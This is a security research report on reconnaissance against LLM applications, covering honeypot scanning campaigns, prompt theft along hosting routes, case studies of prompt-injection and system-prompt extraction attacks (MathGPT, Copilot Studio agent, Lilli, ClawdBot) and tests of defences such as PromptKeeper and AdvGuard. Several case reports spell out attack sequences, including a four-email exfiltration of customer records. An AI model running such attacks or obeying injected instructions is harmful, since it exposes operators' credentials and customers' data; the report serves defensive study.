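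Intruder's scan shows what an attacker could find. Companies learn what attackers look for by setting up honeypots, decoy servers that record every request. GreyNoise, which sells information about internet scanning, ran honeypots posing as Ollama servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. It identified two campaigns with different aims.

One campaign tested for SSRF. Ollama can download a model from an address that the requester supplies, so the attackers supplied addresses they were monitoring and watched for a connection from the server. GreyNoise saw 1,688 of these sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. Nearly all of the campaign's requests had the same technical fingerprint, which suggests a shared tool. GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably security researchers or bounty hunters, some of whom went further than they should have. Zenity Labs'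 *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports the same kind of probing over three weeks in spring 2026. These attackers didn't need an answer from a model, because the incoming connection confirmed that the server had made the request.

The other campaign did use the models' answers. Starting on 28 December 2025, two internet addresses opened 80,469 sessions in eleven days, 88% of the total, and tried more than 70 models. According to GreyNoise, the senders were looking for misconfigured proxies, which are servers that pass requests to a paid model under the owner's account. They sent harmless messages, probably to identify the model behind each server without triggering an alarm. GreyNoise describes only this general aim, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

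| Message | Times sent | What a reply could show |
|---|---|---|
| A greeting | 32,716 | That a model is running |
| A question about the number of US states | 27,778 | That the model gives sensible answers |
| The same question, plus the date and the model's name | 17,979 | Which model it is, and whether it receives the current date |
| An empty message | 8,073 | How the server handles faulty input |
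| A letter-counting puzzle | 2,024 | Roughly how capable the model is |

This is good evidence that attackers use model output for reconnaissance outside the laboratory, but they seem to have wanted the model rather than the systems behind it. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the same question in the logs of his own decoys and read it as a search for open models to use, "not necessarily to exploit them". The security blog mbgsec explains that the best models are expensive, and that using someone else's access keeps the user hidden while the owner pays. It adds that a system with company data or credentials would be much more valuable to find.

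GreyNoise believes the campaign supports a larger operation, because earlier attempts to exploit more than 200 known vulnerabilities came from the same two IP addresses. That history makes a later break-in more plausible, but GreyNoise doesn't describe one that resulted from these questions. The five messages also contain no questions about tools, databases or internal addresses.

The decoys could hardly have attracted such questions, though, because they posed as bare model servers. Someone interested in the parcel company's database would question the assistant on the company's website, and those questions would appear only in the company's own logs. Akamai does have a 2025 figure from a working customer chatbot. According to the Brand Stories Podcast, which was promoting Akamai's new firewall for AI applications, 6% of about 100,000 requests involved suspicious activity. The podcast doesn't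 break this down, and the firewall checks for toxic language and personal data as well as prompt injection. Reconnaissance may account for very little of the 6%, or the firewall may have missed most of the reconnaissance because the questions looked ordinary.

Later decoys recorded somewhat more interest in what a server is connected to. Between February and June 2026, decoys run by Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, received tens of thousands of requests from hundreds of addresses. The senders checked whether a server was running and which model it used, and listed its interfaces, including those through which other software can discover agents. An advisory titled *Active Campaign Detected* mentions a separate reconnaissance campaign against MCP servers.

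Other attackers seem to skip the questions. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes prompts that attackers sent to several kinds of decoy agent to make them run an operating system command. The attackers couldn't see the result directly, so they used a separate channel to check whether the command had run. Such attacks don't depend on anything the model discloses. They suit an attacker who tries the same attack on thousands of servers and doesn't care which ones respond.

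### Prompts copied on the way to the model

Most companies don't run their own models. The parcel company's application would send the model's whole input to a hosting provider. The input might also pass through a router, a service that picks one of many providers for each request, often by price. Every company along the route can read the text.

Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, tracked what happens to text sent in prompts in an experiment led by its research chief, HD Moore. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the researchers sent nearly 2 million prompts containing canaries between July and November 2026. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, the canaries in each prompt were a one-time link, a fake login and a working key to an empty AWS account. Each canary went to one provider in one request, so any later use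 of it showed which request had leaked.

Attackers used canaries from prompts sent to at least three hosting providers. In the largest theft, they took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October and tried some of them within hours. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays an Ars Technica report, they then checked whether the keys opened file storage and two AWS services that hold passwords and configuration settings. They also tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense and to create their own users so they could return. In total, they made tens of thousands of requests to AWS with the stolen keys.

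Moore also noticed that a provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model processed them. No model's answer could have leaked those keys, so he concluded that somebody had copied the requests as they entered the provider's systems. The study therefore doesn't measure how often models disclose what they receive. It also can't provide a leak rate that applies to providers in general. Two hundred keys out of 2 million prompts is one in 10,000, but the thefts were concentrated at a few companies, so a customer's risk depended almost entirely on which company received the prompt.

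Three hosting companies have given explanations, which ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* summarises:

- Together AI said that an AI programming agent had exposed a credential for a code repository, which let an outsider download stored prompts from June and July.
- Phala said that an attacker had compromised one of its servers on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November.
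- Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests to another company's service for more than five months.

Phala's dates fit the theft of the 200 keys, but that alone doesn't prove the two are the same incident. The accounts also differ on what OpenRouter, the router that Dragos used, did about these companies. ENTER.CO reports that OpenRouter removed all three, while Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter removed three providers without naming them.

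Moore sent identical requests through different resellers and found that some of them logged customers' prompts and passed the data to people who later used the canaries. He also recorded visits to his secret links from the systems of a Chinese AI laboratory. Such visits followed more than half of the requests sent to its models from July through October, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection. The visits show that the prompts went further than the customer wanted, but an automated web crawler could have made them.

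In an earlier study of the intermediaries, described in ThreatCluster's *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security*, researchers tested 28 paid and 400 free routers and found that 17 of them, about 4%, used planted AWS keys. Most of the routers were free, so the share is weak evidence about the established services that a company would pay for. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* likewise cautions that the Dragos study doesn't show that all providers leak.

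A copied request is more useful for reconnaissance than almost anything an attacker could learn by questioning the assistant. The security company Security Arsenal describes a researcher who set up a decoy model server. Online directories soon listed it as a free service, and a stranger's programming agent connected to it. The agent's request contained the conversation so far, a list of files, the paths of working folders and a description of every tool the agent could use on its owner's machine. If the parcel company's application had sent its requests to such a server, the operator would have received the exact table names and perhaps the address of the tariff service, but not the database password.

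Dragos also used technical details to find out where its prompts went. It studied images fetched by distant systems, as well as nested error messages, in which one system's error contains another's. It mapped about 2,000 routes this way, although hundreds included a system it couldn't identify. The error messages had revealed parts of the providers' infrastructure to an ordinary customer.

### The speed of use

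Attackers can use a stolen key within seconds. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports on decoy web servers that offered fake AWS credentials. Over six days, six rented cloud machines collected 53 of them and tried each one within ten seconds by requesting the cheapest model in AWS's AI service. The delay in the Dragos study may therefore be the time the thieves took to search the copied prompts for keys.

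Replacing a leaked credential the same day is too slow against such automation. If the parcel company's assistant displayed a cloud key, the company would have to assume that somebody had already used it, replace the key, and check the account for new users.

Attackers may not act as quickly on technical details. A script can recognise an AWS key by its format and test it without knowing anything about the owner, whereas the name `shipments` is useless until the attacker finds a query to attack. In the Dragos study, the planted links were closest to a technical detail, since a link is an address. Visitors opened some of them much later, in one documented case 24 days after the prompt. An attacker who only read a link and noted the address would have left no trace, because a canary is triggered only when someone uses it.

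## Case reports of intrusions into working systems

Most detailed reports of intrusions into working LLM applications come from security researchers who broke into a system, told its owner and then wrote about it. The reports differ in how much permission the researchers had, and in whether the useful information came from the model or from the software around it. In several, the attacker could probably have succeeded without that information.

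### Model output that guided the next step

MathGPT was a public website that answered maths questions with OpenAI's GPT-3. The model was bad at arithmetic, so the application had it write a short Python program for each question, ran the program, and displayed both the program and the answer. In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp tried various questions and began to suspect that the site ran whatever GPT-3 wrote. PromptRiskDB's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection*, a copy of MITRE's record of the case, reports that he first got the site to run a harmless program that printed a greeting, then had GPT-3 write one that listed the server's environment variables, which included the application's key for GPT-3.

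With that key, Stumpp could have used up the application's GPT-3 budget. Another of his requests produced a program that never finished, and the site hung until its server restarted. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, he reported his findings, and the teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the platform it ran on, filtered some prompts and replaced the key. AVID's summary mentions no advance permission.

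In this case, a model's output revealed how an application worked, and an attacker used that knowledge to reach a credential. But Stumpp could have sent the same harmless test without seeing a program, and a wrong guess would have wasted one message. The parcel assistant's hypothetical chart tool would have the same weakness if its programs could read the database's connection string, whether or not customers saw the code.

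In an exercise that MITRE's *ATLAS* dates to August 2024, researchers from the security company Zenity questioned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. Its answers disclosed the name of a search function, Copilot's internal name for an email, and the characters that separate parts of its input. The researchers used all of these in an email containing false bank details for a supplier. When an employee then asked Copilot where to send a payment, it could answer with the attacker's account number.

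The names are presumably the same for every company that uses the product. An attacker could therefore get them by asking the questions from their own account, then use them against another company, whose logs would contain only the email. However, the attack changed what an employee read and did not open any system behind Copilot. It is unclear whether the attack would have failed without the names.

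Zenity's next demonstration did reach customer data. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's service for building agents without programming, and in October 2024 Microsoft published a video of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with it to handle customer requests. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified replica. It read every email sent to a customer service address, looked up the responsible employee in a file, and could fetch records from Salesforce, a widely used customer database. The attacker needed only that email address and four messages:

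1. The first asked for the agent's knowledge sources, and the agent replied with the name of the file.
2. The second asked for its tools. The reply listed the tools for sending email and fetching records, as well as an internal search tool that Microsoft adds to such agents.
3. The third named the file and requested its contents. The agent sent the whole file, which had about ten rows.
4. The fourth told the agent to use the tool for fetching records, and the agent sent dozens of customer records.

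Nobody at the receiving end had to click on or approve anything. According to Zenity, Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical, paid an $8,000 bounty, and fixed it in April 2025, two months after Zenity reported it. The fix seems to be mainly a filter for such prompts, and Zenity warns that other wordings can still get past it.

Of these cases, the replica most clearly shows disclosure leading to stolen data, because both thefts used names from the earlier replies. But the names may not have been necessary. The email and record tools appear to have Microsoft's standard names, which anyone who has built an agent in Copilot Studio could know. The file's name was specific to the target, but an email asking for everything in the agent's knowledge source might have worked just as well. Zenity doesn't report trying such an email.

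Zenity attacked its own replica of McKinsey's agent, and the real agent may have had restrictions that the video didn't show. The demonstration is good evidence of a flaw in Microsoft's live service, but it doesn't show that anyone could have taken McKinsey's data. Zenity nonetheless calls the attack "no theoretical exercise" and faults McKinsey for letting any email trigger its agent.

### Ways through a chatbot that needed no inside knowledge

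A red-team exercise is a simulated attack that tests an organisation's defences. In one such exercise, the French security company Quarkslab got from an ordinary user's account on a customer's production system to an administrator's. To protect the customer, it retells the attack on a mock-up, a medical assistant called FailMed AI. The attack combined several weaknesses:

- The chatbot accepted large numbers of test messages and would repeat web code that a message contained.
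- The website ran that code when it displayed the chatbot's answer.
- The code could read the cookie that keeps a user logged in.
- Each conversation had a predictable address, and the website didn't check who was opening it.

An attacker could plant code in their own conversation and send an administrator a link to it. If the administrator opened the link, the code would send the administrator's cookie to the attacker, who could then use the site as that administrator.

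In Quarkslab's account, the testers learned how the website treated the model's output by sending messages and looking at the results, which is hard to separate from testing for the flaw itself. None of the model's output in the account identifies a database, a server or any other part of the back end. An instruction to keep the system prompt secret would have made no difference. Quarkslab mainly recommends treating every answer from the model as untrusted and neutralising any code in it before displaying it.

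Researchers at Cybernews demonstrated a very similar attack on Lenovo's support chatbot in August 2025. According to MITRE, the chatbot's answer contained harmful code, which stayed in the chat history and ran when a human support agent opened the conversation. The parcel company would have the same problem if its staff reviewed customers' chats on a page that ran code from the assistant's answers.

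Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes an agent that Unit 42 deliberately built to return a working cloud credential. The agent ran on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and hosting AI agents. Whenever someone called the agent, its tool queried the metadata service and passed on the response, which included an access token for the Google-managed account the agent ran under.

That account had far more rights than the agent needed. With the token, Unit 42 could read all the data stored in the cloud project where a customer runs the agent. It could also download software from restricted Google repositories. Unit 42 had found the names of those repositories in the agent's deployment logs, so the model hadn't disclosed those either.

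A harmful version of this would require a company to deploy an attacker's agent, or to run its own agent with a tool that can reach the metadata service, as Unit 42's investment assistant did. Google has since documented these accounts more explicitly and recommends that customers run agents under an account of their own with only the necessary permissions.

The Vertex AI case also shows that a credential can give access where a technical detail does not. Unit 42 used the token to open files that contained the name of a restricted storage area inside Google. It tried to open that area too, but Google's systems denied access because the account lacked permission. Unit 42 argues that the name could still help in a later attack.

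Attackers can also plan from published code instead of a model's answers. In 2026 Microsoft researchers studied the code of a component that runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub. According to MITRE, text they then planted in a test project made Claude read its environment variables and output the Anthropic key among them, slightly altered to get past filters. Anthropic fixed the flaw six days after the researchers reported it.

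### Documentation and error messages

CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, broke into Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, using an AI agent that was given only a domain name. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that on 28 February 2026 the agent gained full access to Lilli's production database within two hours. The agent apparently didn't ask Lilli any questions. The Stack, a technology news site, puts the cost of the intrusion at 20 dollars.

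The agent first found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which didn't require a login. One of these stored users' search queries in the database. Its code handled the text of each query safely but copied the names of the accompanying data fields directly into an SQL command. When the agent saw those names repeated in the database's error messages, it recognised an opportunity for SQL injection. It learned a little more about the structure of the command from each further error, and after fifteen attempts it received live data.

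Technical details did help an attacker here. The agent found an unprotected endpoint through the documentation and used the error messages to correct its attempts one at a time, much as the attacker in the worked example can confirm each part of a guess separately. But the details were useful only to an attacker who could interpret them. CodeWall says that ZAP, a widely used web application scanner, missed the flaw, and that McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing in more than two years.

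None of these details came from Lilli's model. The attack would have worked the same way if McKinsey had configured Lilli to refuse every question about its infrastructure.

The amount of data the agent could reach is less certain. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirms the vulnerability and says it fixed the problem within hours. McKinsey also says its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data.

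The two accounts could both be true. CodeWall could have counted millions of messages without reading them, and the first personal item it mentions is an employee identifier, which isn't client data. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary by an outside blogger, calls the vulnerability credible but says the evidence doesn't fully support the claimed scope. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended his post before publication. If so, the post probably has the basic facts right, though CodeWall was also using it to look for customers.

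Price also said his company considered McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws to be explicit authorisation. CodeWall still asked McKinsey for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action, when it reported the flaw. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* describes the access as unauthorised.

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them. Lilli might then have put confidential information into its answers or ignored its restrictions, without any change to the application's code. The break-in exposed the prompts, whereas prompt-extraction research warns about attackers who read the hidden instructions before breaking in.

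Prompted by the coverage of Lilli, three researchers at the consultancy SRLabs examined another large company's publicly accessible AI assistant and also got in through the software around it (Rehme, Piontek and Marx, *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, 2026). They don't name the company or mention prior permission, but they reported what they found and say the company has since fixed the problems.

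A script that the website sent to every visitor contained the address of the assistant's server. The server used Django, a common web framework, with debug mode on. A single malformed request produced an error page that listed every endpoint, the full system prompt, and the administrator's user name and password. The researchers logged in and could read every conversation and change the assistant's settings.

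The administrative pages also displayed live tokens from Microsoft Entra ID, the service through which the company's users log in. At least one token allowed its holder to look up the profile of anyone in the company's tenant (its own section of the service), which contained millions of accounts. The researchers made one sample request to confirm that the token worked and then reported the problem.

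Rehme and colleagues needed the password to reach the administrative pages, but they might have guessed it without the error page. They joke that they could have found it on Wikipedia's list of the most common passwords. The error page also contained the system prompt, which they didn't need but think would help someone attempting prompt injection. A company that tested only whether its assistant reveals its prompt in conversation would not have found the error page or the weak password.

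In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control pages for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant now called OpenClaw, on the open internet, some without a login. A configuration file gave him credentials for services such as Slack and Anthropic, according to MITRE. He also got the assistant to disclose its system prompt and run commands, in at least one case with full rights inside its container. The prompt can't have added much, since he already had the credentials and could make the assistant run commands.

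### Malicious intrusions

MITRE labels each case study in ATLAS as an exercise or an incident, and all the cases above that appear in ATLAS are exercises. The July 2026 version lists 51 cases after MathGPT, and 13 of them are incidents. The incidents range from benefit fraud with false identities to malware hidden in downloadable models. None of the 13 summaries describes an intruder who questioned an LLM application and used its answers to break into the systems behind it.

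MITRE ATLAS lists discovering an agent's tools and discovering its knowledge sources as separate attack techniques. Copies of the entries in PromptRiskDB show MITRE's grade for both as "demonstrated" and cite the Copilot Studio case as an example. Some other techniques, such as collecting publicly available models and data, have the grade "realized".

ATLAS contains no confirmed malicious case of the kind most relevant to this report. It covers only a selection of attacks, so someone may have published such a case elsewhere.

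The incident closest to this kind of reconnaissance is a 2024 campaign in which attackers stole access to paid language models. They broke into servers through a known flaw in the web framework Laravel and found cloud credentials. To check whether the credentials gave access to a model, they sent deliberately invalid requests and looked at which error came back. They also checked whether the account's owner was logging prompts. This information came from the cloud provider's ordinary software rather than a language model, and the attackers already had the credentials when they made these checks.

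Other attackers have used language models on the victim's own machine. MITRE describes LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025 and attributed to the Russian state-backed group APT28. Once on a computer, it sent plain-language requests to a language model, which wrote the commands for collecting files. The same month, someone slipped code into an official release of Amazon's programming assistant Q. The code told an AI agent to find cloud accounts on the user's machine and delete their contents, but according to AWS, it failed to run because of a syntax error.

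In August 2025, attackers distributed malware through Nx, a tool that developers use to build software. The malware used AI command-line tools on victims' machines to search for files. This differs from a chatbot revealing its back end because the attackers' code was already running on the victim's machine, which makes it discovery rather than reconnaissance in MITRE's terms.

Such malware also gets its information from a different place, the files on the infected machine. If it infected the laptop of an engineer at the parcel company, the AI tool might find a database password in a settings file. Removing table names from the support assistant's tool schemas wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant would have played no part in it. The company would need to keep the malware out, avoid storing passwords in plain files, and restrict what AI tools on its laptops can read.

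### Why a case might go unreported

A company that discovers an SQL injection will normally look for the request that carried it. To link that request to its assistant, the company would also need the earlier conversation in which the assistant disclosed the table name used in the attack. The company may have deleted that conversation or never stored it, and the attacker may have used a different IP address weeks earlier. Even with both records, the company would have to rule out that the attacker guessed the name or saw it in an error message.

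Researchers explain how they got in, and CodeWall could even quote its agent's written reasoning. Criminals rarely explain their methods, and victims have little reason to publish an account. McKinsey's statement on Lilli is four sentences long and doesn't mention SQL injection, the public documentation or the error messages. Without CodeWall's post, outsiders would know that Lilli had a vulnerability but not what kind.

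Such intrusions may also be rare because attackers have easier options, such as known flaws and carelessly stored credentials. The researchers' cases offer some support for this, since missing logs don't affect what they contain. Only the MathGPT and Copilot Studio cases clearly go from a model's answer to data or a credential behind the application, and in both the attacker might have succeeded without the answer. This support is limited, however, because researchers choose what to publish, and someone who gets in through an open debug page has no reason to then question the chatbot.

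The last column of the table is a judgment based on the published accounts.

| Target | Who acted | Information and its source | What they reached | Was the information necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathGPT, 2023 | A user, who reported it afterwards | Signs that the site ran generated code, from the model's output | The application's GPT-3 key | Probably not |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | Security researchers | Internal names, from the model | An employee's search answer | Unclear |
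| Copilot Studio agent, 2025 | Researchers, on their own replica | File and tool names, from the model | A file and customer records | Unclear |
| Medical chatbot | Testers, in a red-team exercise for a customer | How the website displayed answers, from test messages | An administrator's account | Yes, but it included no back-end details |
| Vertex AI agent | Researchers, on their own agent | A cloud token, from a tool built to return it | Stored data and restricted Google software | Yes, the token gave the access |
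| ClawdBot, 2026 | A researcher | Credentials from a configuration file; system prompt from the model | Connected services and command execution | Credentials yes, prompt no |
| Lilli, 2026 | A start-up relying on McKinsey's disclosure policy | Endpoints and query structure, from documentation and error messages | The production database, to a disputed extent | Probably |
| Unnamed company's assistant, 2026 | Researchers, who reported it afterwards | Administrator password, from a debug page | Conversations and live identity tokens | The password yes, but it was guessable |
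| Computers infected by LAMEHUG or the Nx malware, 2025 | Malicious attackers | File locations, from searches on the victim's machine | Files | Yes, but no chatbot disclosed it |

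## Tests of filters, substitutes and decoys

An assistant that writes SQL needs table names, so its developer can't keep every technical detail out of the model's input. The developer can still try to stop these details from reaching outsiders, or to detect when somebody uses one. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, but they usually measure how much of a system prompt an attacker recovers, which is only a rough guide to the risk that a single table name or internal address will leak.

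### Filters that compare answers with protected text

A simple output filter blocks any answer that shares a run of words with the system prompt. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that looked for runs of five words, and concluded that such filters can't prevent extraction in general. An attacker can get around the filter by asking the model to reword the prompt. The filter would also miss many technical details even when the model repeats them exactly, because a detail such as `shipments` is only one word long. If the parcel company blocked that word on its own, the filter would also block ordinary messages to customers about their shipments.

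A filter can compare meaning instead. It turns the answer and the system prompt into lists of numbers that represent their content, and blocks the answer if the lists are too similar. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, point out that translation can defeat this. Their test used a comparison component trained mainly on English text, which would rate a French translation of an English prompt as unrelated to the original. A better component might fix this, but it wouldn't help when a disclosure is spread over several answers. If the parcel assistant names a table in one answer and a column in another, neither answer is very similar to the protected text.

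Jiang and colleagues tested several defences against two attacks, using 79 real system prompts from OpenAI's store for custom chatbots. In the first attack, they sent 16 kinds of request for the prompt. In the second, they asked ordinary questions, such as how the assistant could help, and a separate model reconstructed the prompt from the answers. The table shows the average similarity in meaning between the recovered text and the real prompt, on a scale up to 100, for Llama 3.1 8B.

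| Defence | Requests for the prompt | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| A second model that rewrites suspicious questions | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Filter that compares meaning | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt to extract | 73.2 | 83.0 |

The last row shows the score an attacker would get without learning anything. On ordinary questions, the score with no defence was 7.9 points above that floor. The filter removed only 1.8 of those points, while PromptKeeper removed 5.9.

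PromptKeeper asks how well the system prompt explains an answer. For each answer it calculates

*M* = the average, over all tokens in the answer, of log P(token | system prompt, question, earlier tokens)

The developer works out in advance which values of *M* are typical of answers the model wrote with the system prompt and which of answers it wrote without it. If a new answer fits the first group too well, PromptKeeper discards it. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold so that the check would miss about 5% of leaking answers. A looser threshold lets the model follow the developer's instructions more closely, because every useful answer depends on the system prompt to some extent.

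PromptKeeper then generates a new answer using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions, because a refusal would itself disclose information about the hidden prompt. In one demonstration, the hidden prompt limited an email assistant to 100 words. The attacker had the model repeat sentences that each contained a different guess at the limit. A version of PromptKeeper that returned nothing when it detected a leak did so only for guesses near 100, which revealed the limit.

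The same trick would be useful against the parcel assistant. An attacker who doesn't know whether the model made up a table name could have it repeat a list of candidates. If a badly designed filter blocked only the real name, the refusal would confirm it.

PromptKeeper needs the model's probability for every token, which many commercial services don't provide. It also takes a lot of computation when the hidden text changes with each question, as it does in any application that uses retrieval. When it raises a false alarm at the parcel company, the customer gets an answer generated without the refund rules.

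Other defences check the user's message before the main model receives it. *Proxy Barrier* has a second model repeat the message word for word, and treats a failure as a sign of an attack. Its best reported effectiveness is 98.8%. This should work well against messages that try to override a model's instructions, but it would not flag a polite question about which tools the assistant has, because any model can repeat one.

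### Substitutes for the system prompt

*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original system prompt with a substitute that has the same function but doesn't reveal the original if someone extracts it. A model normally converts a prompt's words into numbers. ProxyPrompt searches for suitable numbers directly, adjusting them over 50 passes through a set of representative questions.

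This requires access to the model's internals. Someone who rents a model over the internet can usually send it only text, so, as Zheng and colleagues explain, the company that runs the model would have to build the defence into its service. They achieved an 18.4% reduction with a long instruction and call this the practical upper bound for prompt-based protection without such access. That conclusion seems too strong, because they tested only two instructions. *PSM* (2025), for example, optimises the prompt's wording to leak less while remaining as useful, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

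*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method closely related to ProxyPrompt. The substitute prompt matched the original on eight measures of usefulness. Two of three attempts to recover the original generally failed, including one that used access to the model's internals. The third also used that access and recovered individual words but no meaningful text. These results are more reassuring for a company that wants to stop competitors from copying its prompt than for one that wants to hide a table name, which a single recovered word could reveal.

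A substitute must also preserve whatever the application needs. If the parcel assistant's model fills in the address of the tariff service, the model must still be able to produce that address after the company replaces the prompt. A substitute does not protect a staff manual that retrieval adds later, or a database error that arrives as a tool result.

### Detection across a conversation

In October 2026, Nayan and colleagues published AdvGuard, which looks for attempts at extraction in a user's whole series of messages. It sees only the messages, so it needs no access to the system prompt, the answers or the model. It has three stages:

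1. A small language model scores each message from 0 to 1 for signs of prompt extraction. AdvGuard blocks messages that score above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the similarity exceeds a threshold. It then adds up the similarities within each group of linked messages and uses a statistical test to pick out groups with unusually high totals.
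3. A neural network examines how the messages in such a group are linked and decides whether it is an attack. If so, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

A group of 30 linked messages has 29 links, so if their average similarity is 0.7, the group's total is about 20. A customer who keeps rewriting a complaint could reach the same total as an attacker who keeps rewording a question about the prompt. The third stage is meant to tell them apart, for instance by checking whether each message builds on the last or they all return to a single one.

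Nayan and colleagues tested the detector AdvGuard on messages from four published attack methods mixed with harmless ones from five public collections, at a ratio of one to nine. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack messages, depending on the combination, and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. The most difficult attack was LeakAgent, which uses a trained agent to write its questions. Two existing detectors, PromptGuard and LLM Guard, caught only about 35% and 71% of its messages. On collections of real multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack message and wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of the harmless ones. It also performed almost perfectly against attack methods left out of its training.

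The researchers then let two of the attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, respond to the defended application's output. The table shows the range of results across both attacks and four models. The first results column shows the share of prompts that the attacker recovered in full, possibly with other text around them.

| Defence | Full prompt recovered | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74–98% | 0.81–0.99 |
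| Protective instructions before and after the user's message | 37–95% | 0.64–0.99 |
| Output filter | 9–33% | 0.33–0.63 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1–14% | 0.09–0.30 |
| PromptKeeper | 0–3% | 0.01–0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 1–9% | 0.02–0.25 |

The output filter stopped most complete copies but let much of the meaning through in reworded form. AdvGuard performed almost as well as PromptKeeper with far less access. It added about 33 milliseconds per message, a delay that a customer waiting for an answer wouldn't notice.

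These attackers adapted to the application's answers, but they used published attack methods without redesigning them to get around AdvGuard. An attacker who knew how AdvGuard worked could vary the subject of each question or use several accounts. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but argue that such evasion would make extraction slower and less efficient. That may be true for a long prompt, but an attacker who wants one table name doesn't need many questions.

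The second and third stages also start late, because they wait until a group contains 30 related messages. Shorter histories gave poor results. In one test, AdvGuard caught 62% of attack messages with a minimum of 10 and 98% with a minimum of 30. Zheng and colleagues needed fewer than five turns on average to extract prompts from closed models, and Zenity's attack on its replica of McKinsey's agent took four emails. Only the first stage would be active against such short attacks. That stage caught at least 95% of attacks with few false alarms in tests on separate messages, but it caught only 69% when the attacks were mixed into conversations, and on one collection it wrongly flagged 18% of harmless messages.

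The tests have other gaps that matter for connected infrastructure. The prompts that the adaptive attacks tried to recover came from a public list of prompts that assign the model a role, such as food critic. The four models were small or old, including GPT-2, from 2019. AdvGuard also can't inspect instructions that reach the model through a web page or a document.

### Capability questions and false alarms

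The harmless messages in the main test included maths problems, film reviews and general instructions, which look nothing like questions about a system prompt. But the parcel company's customers ask about the assistant's capabilities in the same words an attacker might use, and no detector can distinguish a customer from an attacker if their messages are identical. A detector could give more weight to questions that customers rarely ask, such as what data type a tool's input has, but it would still miss an attacker who stopped before asking them.

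Even a detector that seldom makes mistakes will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the parcel assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, and 10 of them are hostile. A detector catches 90% of the hostile conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- real alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

Of about 109 flagged conversations a day, only 9 come from attackers, or one in twelve. If an employee needs five minutes to read each one, reviewing them all takes about nine hours a day. If the application instead cuts off every flagged conversation, it turns away 100 honest customers a day.

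In the mix that Nayan and colleagues used, one conversation in ten was hostile. The same detector would raise 990 alarms on that mix, 900 of them real, and its F1 would be 0.90, compared with 0.15 at the parcel company. A published F1 score is therefore of little use to a company that doesn't know how often attackers question its own assistant.

Their false-alarm rate is also per message, not per conversation. If each message independently has a 3.4% chance of a false alarm, a harmless conversation of five messages has a 16% chance of at least one. Real errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower the figure, but it would still be well above 3.4%.

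### Canaries and decoy details

A canary should cause far fewer false alarms, because an honest user has no reason to touch it. The parcel company could add a second internal address to the assistant's instructions and describe it as an archive of old tariffs. The address would lead only to a program that records requests. A customer asking about a parcel would never cause a request to it, so a request would warn the company that somebody had probably read the assistant's instructions and was trying to use them.

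A false table name could work the same way. The company would raise an alarm whenever the name appeared in a tool's input or a database query, even if the query failed. Using a different name in each location would show whether the leak came from the system prompt or from a staff manual. The application could also generate a new name for every conversation, much as Dragos gave each of its test prompts its own canaries. The company could then trace an attempted intrusion to the conversation that disclosed the name, a link that victims normally can't establish.

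Decoys also make real details less useful to an attacker. In the earlier worked example, an attacker who knew the database type and the table name had a 99.6% chance of success. That chance drops to about 50% if the assistant discloses one real table name and one false one, the attacker can't tell them apart, and the company shuts out anyone who uses the false one. With four false names, it drops to 20%. The attacker might do better, because the assistant's ordinary answers contain hints about which tables it really uses.

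A canary in a prompt can raise false alarms. The model might try to use the fake archive when a customer asks about last year's prices, and the company's own security scanner might visit the address. An instruction telling the model to ignore the archive would expose the decoy to anyone who extracted the prompt. If the address is internal, an attacker can trigger the alarm only after finding a way to send requests into the company's network. The canary won't detect someone who only collects details, and it doesn't fix the flaw that the attacker is looking for.

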